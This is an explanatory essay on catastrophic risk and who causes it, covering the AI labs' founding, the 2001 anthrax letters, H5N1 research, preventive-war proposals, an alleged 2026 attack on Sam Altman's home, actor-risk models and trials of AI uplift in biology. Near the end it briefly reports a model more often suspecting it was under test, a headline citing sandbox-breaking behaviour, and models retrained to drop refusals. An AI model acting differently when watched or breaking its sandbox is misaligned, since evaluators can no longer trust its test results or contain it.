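The German army started a uranium project in 1939, but by 1942 its leaders had decided that a bomb would not be ready in time for the war. The Allies did not learn how little Germany had achieved until November 1944, when American investigators seized papers in Strasbourg. By then the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos when he heard that Germany had no bomb. Almost everyone else stayed, and the United States dropped the bombs on Japan, which the letter had not mentioned.

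Even keeping fission research secret backfired. American physicists eventually stopped publishing on it, and in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed the absence of papers, guessed the reason and wrote to Stalin.

In 1954, Einstein told the chemist Linus Pauling that signing the letter had been the one great mistake of his life, though the danger from Germany had given him some justification. His assessment seems fair, because the letter was defensible given what he knew in 1939. The worse failure came in 1944, when the people in charge continued the project after the original reason for it had disappeared.

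### Three companies founded by people who feared AI

The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all decided to build AI despite worrying about its dangers. Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. The next year, Legg told an interviewer that he considered AI the number one risk for the century. Legg and Hassabis met Peter Thiel, an important early investor, through a conference organised by Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders asked for an ethics board and a ban on military use.

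That sale alarmed other people. On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was almost definitely no. In that case, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the founders' correspondence. A month later, Altman proposed that a foundation should own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Five people, including Altman, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide what that meant when it was unclear.

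In January 2016, a correspondent whose name is redacted warned Musk that OpenAI's plan to publish its work might increase the risk to the world. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, agreed that open research could help someone unscrupulous if AI improved very suddenly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI. He therefore thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal. Until then, he favoured sharing everything because it helped with recruitment.

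OpenAI's founders feared particular people as well as the technology. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and accused it of a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". By the following year, his colleagues were worried about him too. OpenAI (2024) says that Musk demanded majority ownership, absolute control and the post of chief executive in a planned for-profit company. In an email listed by Tech Emails, Sutskever told Musk that he and his colleagues shared Musk's concern that DeepMind's Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". Notes from August 2017 record that Sutskever and his colleague Greg Brockman refused to compromise on the condition that no single person could have absolute control of AGI.

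Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, started a competitor, xAI, in 2023, and sued OpenAI. Altman testified that the founders had felt no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). A jury then found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), so the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. The founders wrote their emails years before the lawsuit, which makes the emails better evidence of their motives than the testimony, although OpenAI and the litigants chose which ones to release.

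Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021. In a 2023 statement, Anthropic argued that some safety research needs the most capable models, so a safety company has to build them. It also said it had finished a first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen not to release it publicly then. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude four months later.

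### Did safety advocates speed up AI?

OpenAI's safety mission quickly became a plan for growth that a purely commercial company could have adopted. In July 2017, Sutskever wrote that to be in the business of building safe AGI, OpenAI needed to produce the best AI results every year, go from 600 to 5,000 graphics processors as soon as possible, and have an "overwhelming hardware advantage".

People worried about AI also supplied AI developers with money and methods. Musk gave OpenAI $38 million, and Open Philanthropy pledged it $30 million in 2017. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype founder who funds much AI safety work, invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train an AI on people's judgements of which of two attempts was better. They meant it as safety research, but OpenAI later used the method to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT, which brought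 the industry its first hundred million users.

Much of the progress in AI would have happened anyway. Google, Facebook and Baidu were already investing heavily in neural networks before OpenAI existed. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, and Google had a capable chatbot before ChatGPT. But Google had been reluctant to release it, and moved much faster once OpenAI had shown that the public wanted one. Safety advocates therefore probably made the race start earlier and added competitors to it, though nobody can say how many years earlier.

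The overlap between safety funders and AI investors has also somewhat reduced trust in the movement. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, the researcher Parker Thayer argued that people in the same funding networks as the AI companies had spread his warning. Ough (2026), in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, reports that Thayer named Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who both fund safety work and invested in Anthropic. Musk called the affair a "psy op". Tallinn and Moskovitz would say that they invested to help steer a more careful company. Musk owns a rival, and Coxon had left before his Anthropic shares vested, so there is little reason to think the warning was staged. There is still a conflict of interest, because people who may profit from an AI company are paying for research on whether such companies are safe.

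### The anthrax letters of 2001

The anthrax letters made 17 people ill, in addition to those they killed. Bruce Ivins, the FBI's suspect, had worked for two decades at the US Army's biodefence institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland, where he helped to develop anthrax vaccines. Investigators suggested that his vaccine programme was in trouble and that an attack would show the country how much it needed such a programme. If they were right, Ivins killed people with anthrax partly to save a programme meant to protect people from it.

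The evidence against Ivins was circumstantial. Investigators used genetic tests to link the anthrax in the letters to a flask that he kept, though other people also had access to material from it. In 2011, a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the tests were consistent with this link but did not prove it, and that the government had overstated their strength. The committee reviewed only the science, so it did not judge whether Ivins was guilty. The FBI had earlier spent years wrongly pursuing a former Army scientist, Steven Hatfill, and in 2008 the government agreed to pay him a settlement worth $5.8 million.

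The government responded to the attack by paying for much more biodefence research. Congress's auditors later warned that high-containment laboratories had multiplied since 2001 and that no federal agency knew how many there were. The extra research may produce better vaccines, but it also gives more people the kind of access to pathogens that the FBI believes Ivins abused.

### The H5N1 experiments

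In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each made a version of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. None of the ferrets that caught either virus this way died of it. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but hardly ever spread between people. The researchers wanted to find out whether it could, so that governments would prepare and would recognise the warning signs in wild viruses.

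That December, a US advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that might help someone repeat the work. Influenza researchers agreed to a 60-day pause, but it was extended and lasted a year. A World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication, and in March 2012 the board reversed its position and backed publishing revised versions of the papers, voting unanimously for Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. The journals published both in full within three months.

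Publication was an information hazard, but the viruses themselves could also have escaped. In 2014, the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby estimated this danger from past accidents in American laboratories. They put the chance that a worker would become infected at 0.2 per cent per laboratory per year, and the chance that such an infection would start a wider outbreak at between 5 and 60 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a yearly chance of a pandemic of between about 0.01 and 0.1 per cent for each laboratory doing this work. Ten laboratories working for ten years would carry a total risk of between 1 and 10 per cent.

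Fouchier replied that these figures came from less secure laboratories and ignored precautions such as vaccinating staff. He put the expected frequency for his own work at less than once in 33 billion years. That figure is hard to accept because it allows almost no chance that a precaution will fail unexpectedly. The 1977 influenza, which most researchers trace to a laboratory or a vaccine trial, is one reason to allow for such failures.

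The benefits are just as hard to measure. Virologists check wild H5N1 for mutations that such experiments have identified, including when the virus spread through American dairy cattle in 2024. But critics argue that safer experiments could have provided much of the same information, and nobody has shown that the 2011 work prevented an outbreak. The US government has since changed its rules on such research several times, including by halting new funding from 2014 to 2017.

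### Proposals for preventive war

In the first years of the Cold War, some intelligent people wanted to fight the Soviet Union before it had many nuclear weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued after 1945 that the West should threaten war unless Moscow accepted international control of atomic energy. He hoped the threat would be enough, but in a 1959 interview, when he was leading Britain's campaign for nuclear disarmament, he acknowledged that he had been prepared to carry it out.

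In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet nuclear test, the US Navy Secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly proposed starting a war to "compel cooperation for peace". The State Department disowned the speech. A few days later, the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bomb sites in a week if ordered to. President Truman rejected preventive war. Eisenhower privately wondered in 1953 whether duty to future generations might require it, but his government ruled it out the following year.

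Casualty estimates help to explain why an early attack on the Soviet Union was tempting. In 1949, a US military committee estimated that the planned atomic attack on Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people. By 1961, the Joint Chiefs expected a full nuclear war to kill 212 million in the Soviet Union and China. On those figures, an early attack would save lives on average if it cut the chance of the later war by just 1.3 percentage points.

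But the 2.7 million covered only the bombing. The same committee concluded that the attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender, and that Soviet armies could still advance into Western Europe. A preventive war might therefore have killed tens of millions. Forgoing war in 1950 also did not make a later war certain, since none came, though the danger may still have been large.

### Yudkowsky's call for an enforced treaty

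In March 2023, Yudkowsky proposed in *Time* magazine that governments agree to an indefinite worldwide ban on large AI training runs, with no exceptions for armies. Governments would shut down the big computing clusters and track the sale of advanced chips. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, the governments in the agreement should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that nuclear powers should be willing to run some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

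He wanted states to announce the rule in advance and use force only against a violator, much as they have threatened force over nuclear weapons. A government could avoid a strike by not building the cluster, whereas the Soviet Union could not have avoided a surprise preventive war by changing its behaviour. He did not call for nuclear first strikes or violence by individuals, though critics often describe the proposal as a call to bomb data centres or even to launch nuclear strikes.

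The proposal could still start a war, as he openly accepted. He was willing to risk one because he thinks the most likely result of building superhuman AI with anything like current methods is that everyone on Earth dies. But the argument also works with a lower probability. If enforcement removed a 5 per cent chance of AI killing all 8 billion people, it would save 400 million lives on average. An 8 per cent chance of a nuclear war that killed 5 billion people would result in the same average number of deaths.

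The calculation depends on the strikes working, and Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor gives some reason to doubt that they would. Israel wanted to stop Saddam Hussein getting a nuclear weapon. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later found that Iraq had not been firmly committed to building one, and that the attack pushed it into a larger, secret programme. A government that lost a data centre might similarly hide the next one, or spread the computing across many sites. Agreement among the major powers would make this harder, so the treaty matters more to Yudkowsky's plan than the airstrikes do.

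### The attack on Sam Altman's home

A few people have used violence themselves rather than wait for governments to act. The FBI agent Villalobos (2026), in *Criminal Complaint*, alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a lit Molotov cocktail at Altman's property in San Francisco early on 10 April 2026. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate but injured nobody. At about 5 a.m. he allegedly struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there with incendiary devices and a jug of kerosene.

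He was also carrying a document that discussed "our impending extinction" and listed the names and apparent addresses of AI executives and investors. Its author wrote that if he was going to advocate killing he must "lead by example".

Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to destroy property with explosives and with possessing an unregistered firearm, which under federal law includes incendiary devices. The charges carry maximum sentences of 20 and 10 years respectively, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). The local US attorney said he would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials. California prosecutors also charged him with two counts of attempted murder, of Altman and a security guard, according to Newsmax's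 *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026). The state charges carry between 19 years and life.

On 5 May, Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges. His lawyer blamed a mental health crisis "and not any desire to harm", according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). She later said he had been suffering from acute psychosis. Prosecutors complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report, according to Courthouse News. In June, police were looking for a possible accomplice, a woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, according to Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026). On 8 July, a judge set his preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

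Moreno-Gama had contacted two campaign groups, PauseAI, which wants to halt the most dangerous AI development, and Stop AI, which protests outside AI companies. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he joined PauseAI's public forum about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. PauseAI found no explicit call to violence in them, though it had flagged one as ambiguous. In a December 2025 message, he wrote that it was "time to actually act". On Stop AI's forum, he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and he stopped posting after the group told him it would.

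Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. Stop AI had already had trouble with one of its founders, Sam Kirchner. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers reported to police that Kirchner had threatened to murder people at its offices. He had allegedly assaulted a Stop AI leader during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He was still missing in April.

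### Does apocalyptic talk encourage violence?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who follows these groups critically, told Goldman that repeated claims of imminent extinction can radicalise young and anxious followers even if nobody calls for violence. Someone who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone could conclude that killing the executives is self-defence.

Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, draws on other extremist movements to make a similar argument, that belief in a coming apocalypse makes people more tolerant of risk and readier to support extreme acts. Her examples include the Islamic State and the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity. But the dead included a landlord, a Border Patrol agent and two of the group's own associates, so fear of AI explains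 little about who died. Abrams also cites a poll in which nearly 40 per cent of Americans said they were living in the end times, but that belief is too common to be used to identify the few who turn violent.

Much of the frightening language about AI also comes from the industry. Abrams quotes Altman and Musk and mentions an Anthropic post about losing control of AI. If such talk causes violence, asking campaigners to be quiet would leave some of the most widely heard warnings in place.

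Campaigners reply that they give frightened people an alternative to violence. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that the attack made nonviolent organising "all the more important". PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, called its work "a peaceful, democratic path", according to Duffy in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, points to the Luddites, the English textile workers who began breaking machines after nobody listened to their complaints. He thinks ignoring people's concerns breeds resentment, and that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of campaign groups.

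The April case does not settle the argument. Moreno-Gama had access to a peaceful movement for two years, and if the charges are true, it did not stop him. But nobody can count the people who might have become violent without such a movement. His mental health also makes the case harder to interpret, since a person with psychosis may take up whatever fear is current. And extinction is not the only grievance. Duffy cites reports that three days before the attack, someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councilman and left a note opposing data centres.

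Such violence could hardly have made anyone safer. OpenAI has other managers and thousands of employees, so killing Altman would probably not have stopped its work for long. It might have made AI companies more secretive, and Fournes worried that attacks would discredit the peaceful majority. The Stanford sociologist Doug McAdam told Duffy that a violent fringe can instead make moderates look more credible. Even if he is right, moderates can benefit only while the public sees them as separate from the people throwing firebombs.

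### Cremer and Kemp's challenge

People who try to prevent a catastrophe have to decide which dangers matter most and how much harm to others is acceptable in avoiding them. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that existential risk research had left these decisions to a small and unrepresentative group. They called the field's dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach", which combines the belief that humans should greatly enhance themselves through technology, the view that more happy lives make the world better, and a strong concern for the very distant future.

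Cremer and Kemp thought these values affected the science. If an existential catastrophe means losing a vast technological future, then choosing to stop certain technologies can count as one, while a famine that kills millions may hardly matter. They also feared that a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction could seem to justify almost any sacrifice, including mass surveillance. They wanted clearer methods, more varied researchers and a say for ordinary citizens in how much risk to accept. Cremer wrote that some colleagues had urged them not to publish, partly for fear of losing funding.

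The most persuasive answer is that people don't need unusual values to want to prevent human extinction. Extinction would kill everyone now alive, and the philosophers Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, applied to the present generation, justifies spending far more on prevention. Researchers in the field also disagree about population ethics and the far future. Ord's *The Precipice* gives several reasons to care about humanity's survival, including what people owe to past generations.

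Wider participation would not guarantee caution. Voters in several democracies have supported governments that built nuclear arsenals. A small group can also be right, as the few astronomers who first took asteroid impacts seriously were.

These answers justify the field's concern with extinction better than they justify letting a few people act on that concern for everyone. Shulman and Thornley were trying to persuade governments, which voters can remove. But Altman's 2015 plan would have left five people to judge how AGI should serve the world, and the people of Rotterdam had no vote on whether the ferret experiments were worth the risk.

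## Few powerful actors or many weak ones?

Kemp expects a few powerful institutions to cause most of the danger, while Rees and Turchin fear a world in which millions of people can each do enormous harm. Both sides could accept that powerful actors are better at hard things and that weak actors are far more numerous. They disagree about which fact matters more, and the answer depends on how hard it is to cause a catastrophe.

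Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, built a mathematical model to compare a few powerful actors with many weak ones as sources of biological attacks. Even an actor with few resources could in principle do worldwide damage with such an attack.

### Sandberg and Nelson's risk chain

The model treats an attack as a chain of N steps, from forming the intention to causing a biological event, all of which an actor must pass. If the steps are independent and the chance of passing each one is p, the chance of passing them all is pᴺ. Someone with a 50% chance at each of ten steps would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts.

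The chance of passing a step rises with the actor's power, which roughly means its money, skill and equipment. Sandberg and Nelson assume that it rises along an S-shaped curve. Very weak actors nearly always fail. Over a middle range, extra power helps a lot, and beyond that it helps little because success is already almost certain. The standard formula for such a curve is:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g(x − x₀)))

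Here x is the actor's power, x₀ is the difficulty of the step, and g sets how sharply the curve rises. An actor whose power equals the difficulty passes half the time.

Sandberg and Nelson also assume that power follows a power law, a pattern in which small values are very common and large ones are rare. Personal fortunes roughly follow this pattern. In a simple version, actors with ten times as much power are a tenth as common.

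The expected number of successful attacks at any level of power is the number of actors at that level multiplied by pᴺ. When an attack requires many steps, pᴺ is so small for weak actors that their numbers cannot make up for it. Sandberg and Nelson therefore conclude that if a biological event occurred, a powerful actor would probably be responsible. As the number of steps falls, however, weak actors can quickly overtake powerful ones as the likely source.

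This conclusion is about who would be responsible if an event happened. It gives no estimate of how likely an event is.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are a million weak actors with a 10 per cent chance of passing each step, and ten strong ones with a 90 per cent chance. The table shows how many successes to expect from each group if every actor tries once.

| Number of steps | Weak actors (1,000,000) | Strong actors (10) |
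|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0001 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 1 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 7.3 |

With ten steps, the strong group is about 35,000 times more likely than the weak group to be responsible for any given success, but with five steps the weak group is more likely to be responsible.

The reversal happens because the chances multiply. A strong actor is nine times as likely as a weak one to pass a single step, so its advantage grows ninefold with each step. Over six steps, it is about 531,000 times as likely to succeed, which outweighs the weak group's 100,000-fold advantage in numbers. Over five steps, it is only about 59,000 times as likely, so the weak group has more successes. Removing one step multiplies the weak group's successes by ten but the strong group's by only 1.1.

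Making steps easier has a smaller effect than removing them. If a new tool doubled the weak actors' chance of completing each of the ten steps to 20 per cent, their expected number of successes would rise a thousandfold, but only to 0.1.

The example also assumes every actor wants to attack. If all ten strong actors tried but only one in a thousand weak ones did, the weak group would not overtake the strong one until only two steps remained. Strong actors may also lack a motive, since a government that attacks would put its own country at risk.

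### One hard step, or linked steps

Sandberg and Nelson find that if the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on who can succeed. If weak actors have a one-in-a-million chance of completing one of the five steps in the example, and strong actors have a 50% chance, the weak group's expected successes fall from 10 to 0.0001 and the strong group's from 5.9 to 3.3. Even if technology removed the other four steps, the strong group would still have five times as many expected successes as the weak group.

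Michael Montague, a researcher at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, believes that biology has such a step. In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (2023), he argues that only a novel organism could cause a worldwide catastrophe, and that nobody can calculate from its design whether it would spread. Finding out would take slow, expensive testing, which he estimates is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps. He thinks AI would not help much, because the missing information is about the outside world. He concludes that only well-resourced actors who intend harm could succeed, so governments should look for large secret programmes instead of restricting what thousands of small laboratories can do.

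Montague's figures are judgements, and his conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the organism must be new. He reasons that doctors would recognise a known disease and already have vaccines or treatments for it. But the 1977 influenza was an old strain and still spread around the world.

Other experts doubt that any one step is decisive. In interviews for *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), many of them described several imperfect layers of defence, like slices of Swiss cheese. No layer stops every attempt, and removing one would not guarantee that an attack succeeds. If they are right, weakening several layers at once could raise the risk much more than weakening each alone.

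The steps may not be independent either. Suppose that 100 of the million weak actors are highly skilled, with a 90 per cent chance at every step. The group's average chance at each step is still almost exactly 10 per cent, but over ten steps these 100 people would produce about 35 successes, ten times as many as the strong group. A group's average therefore doesn't show how dangerous its most skilled members are. If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins mailed the anthrax letters of 2001, he was a highly skilled actor of this kind.

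### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

AI could change the comparison by making steps easier for people with little training. The best evidence on this is a randomised trial run in Massachusetts between June and August 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques.

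The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, each person worked without technical instruction on five tasks that together stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The staff assessing the results did not know which group had produced them.

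Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, though chance could explain even that gap. AI users also tended to get further through the intermediate stages of each task.

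Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.6. Amodei estimated a doubling or tripling. A doubling falls within that range, but a tripling does not. The two estimates may not describe quite the same thing.

If a process had ten independent steps, making each one 1.4 times as likely to succeed would make overall success about 29 times as likely. The trial showed no sign of this compounding. The estimated gain for the three core tasks together was a factor of 1.3, no larger than for a single task, although this estimate was just as uncertain.

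The trial provides little evidence about the core tasks, because so few participants finished them that it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would finish.

Participants also faced fewer obstacles than an attacker would. They did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project, so even those who finished did not show they could build a virus alone.

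Other factors may have made AI look less useful than it could be. The models often gave wrong answers on the DNA sequence analysis task, and novices may have been unable to spot the mistakes. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a manual skill. But people who used AI more did no better at growing cells, so heavier use alone might not have helped.

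The most serious limit is that nearly all the work used models that are now at least 16 months old. Hong and colleagues' result is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give novices the skills of virologists, but they warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

### From test results to the risk of an epidemic

A laboratory trial can measure skill but not how many attacks to expect. Righetti built a model at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, to estimate that number. The model covers epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people and are started by a "lone wolf", which he defines as one to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation.

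The model has six inputs:

1. how many people there are with various levels of training;
2. what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory;
3. what share could get past the practical obstacles and the authorities;
4. what share would try in a given year;
5. how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic;
6. how many people the epidemic would kill.

Righetti then considers a future AI system that lets another 10 per cent of science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and can also help plan an attack. Without further precautions, he estimates that the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, and the average death toll from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six specialists and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work and gave slightly lower figures, with a typical estimate of 0.6 per cent for the yearly chance once such a system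 exists.

His inputs produce the same kind of reversal as Sandberg and Nelson's model. They imply that before AI assistance, biologists with laboratory doctorates make up about half of the skilled people who would try an attack in a given year, even though there are only 150,000 of them. With it, they make up less than a tenth, and people with only a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics make up about 70 per cent. There are 20 million such graduates, so a small change in their abilities adds many capable people.

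The least certain input is the share of people who would try. Righetti estimates it at below one in a million per year for every group, based on only a handful of past cases. His range for the yearly risk after the change is 0.15 to 13 per cent. The low end matches his central estimate for today, which would mean AI had not raised the risk. The model is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for predicting a number of deaths.

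In Hong's trial, the AI group finished the core tasks slightly less often than the internet group, which gives no sign that mid-2025 models had reached Righetti's threshold. But the trial was too small to rule this out. At the top of its statistical range, the AI group's true success rate would be about 17 per cent, more than 10 percentage points above the internet group's.

### What Anthropic concludes about its own models

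More recent evidence comes mainly from the developers, which test their models before release. Anthropic uses two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, the lower mostly about weak actors and the higher mostly about strong ones. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the rare experts whom even a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

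In September 2026, Anthropic judged with some uncertainty that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. It had found the higher threshold much harder to judge for the earlier Mythos 5 than for previous models. Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so AI does not benefit only weak actors.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the higher threshold for Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes some of the results. Teams used the model on research exercises. In one, on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model,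 Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were.

Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but doubts that this kind of test would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. Anthropic's case also rests on a weakness that a later model, or a more skilful team, might overcome. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* finds that most of the case for that model depended on its failure to show good strategic judgement and expert-level ideas in exercises with people. Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to express suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic acknowledges makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

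AI may already be further along in helping with cyberattacks, which require no laboratory skill. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Such an ability comes close to removing steps for a human attacker.

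### How quickly dangerous abilities spread

Developers try to restrict which of a model's capabilities the public can use. Anthropic, for example, sells the same underlying model in two versions. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations must apply for the less restricted Mythos. Fable blocks most biology research tasks. Help Net Security reports that version 5.2 blocked about 40 per cent fewer biology requests than its predecessor, though Anthropic says its protection is equally robust. Fewer blocks help legitimate researchers, but outsiders cannot easily check whether they also help people who would misuse the model.

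These controls work only while the model runs on the developer's computers. People can retrain a downloaded model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. The controls can therefore protect the public only until downloadable models are as capable as closed ones.

The best downloadable AI models are now months behind the best public closed ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated from general benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the gap on 3 December was about three months for the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and about six months for the best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

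Neither source measured biology. If the three-month lag applied to biology, people could already download a model about as capable as Anthropic's models were in early September, when Mythos 5.1 had reached the lower threshold. With a six-month lag, they could download one in about March 2027. The lag could be longer if developers leave dangerous biology out of the training data.

In *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks*, the biosecurity researcher Jeff Kaufman argues that wider access makes past biological attacks a poor guide to future ones. Attacks by small groups have killed very few people, but he expects the amount of knowledge, talent, motivation and resources needed to cause a catastrophic pandemic to keep falling, which would change who tries. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* argues that attacks have been rare mostly because of technical limits, and predicts that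 many people will be willing to attack once those limits disappear.

In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni is unconvinced. He accepts that an uncontrolled AI model could help with the middle of the process, but thinks obtaining a suitable pathogen and spreading it effectively would remain big obstacles. He also asks why an angry loner would attempt this when he could buy a rifle. That is a good question about people who want to kill a crowd, but a rifle is no use to the rare person who wants to kill millions, and Kaufman's argument requires only a few such people.

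### States and organised groups

Cassidy Nelson, one of the model's two creators, now thinks AI companies focus too narrowly on lone attackers. *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) argues that safety work concentrates on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". Tests of whether an AI can help with a pandemic virus also reveal little about chemical weapons or explosives, which involve different technical steps. Companies lack the secret intelligence needed to judge these threats, and governments lack the companies' data on suspicious users, so Hersman and Nelson want the two to share information.

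The worked example supports their concern about groups. If we add 1,000 organisations of middling power, each with a 50% chance of succeeding at each step, they would produce about one success with ten steps, fewer than the strong actors' 3.5. With five steps, they would produce 31, more than the weak and strong actors combined. Lone individuals become the main danger only when the number of steps falls to four. If AI removes steps gradually, the most likely culprit for some time could be a group like Aum Shinrikyo. Kallenborn and Ackerman would reply that 1,000 such groups do not exist, because so few ideologies call for mass death.

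Organised groups are already using AI for ordinary violence. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the Islamic State trains supporters in person to use AI, and that a study of Boko Haram, a Nigerian extremist group, found that the group uses AI to plan attacks. More effective conventional attacks are therefore the most likely way for terrorists to misuse AI. Such attacks could kill many people but would fall far short of a global catastrophe.

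The evidence on states is more worrying. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably still have offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Anthropic says its models could speed up these programmes. Mauroni doubts that governments would want AI to design new weapons, because known ones would serve them well enough and a mass attack would leave other evidence of who was responsible. The risk of being identified may deter a government from using such weapons, but fear of retaliation did not stop the Soviet Union from developing them.

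Righetti agrees that state programmes need their own analysis. He chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed now, so future AI could make the biggest difference to them. That is a sensible way to measure AI's effect, but it doesn't show whether lone attackers with such AI would be more dangerous than states.

The worked example also leaves out accidents, which can cause harm without every step in the chain. A state laboratory that grows a contagious pathogen can start an outbreak without planning an attack or choosing a target. Powerful actors do much more of this work than lone actors, so counting accidents would increase the powerful actors' share of the danger.
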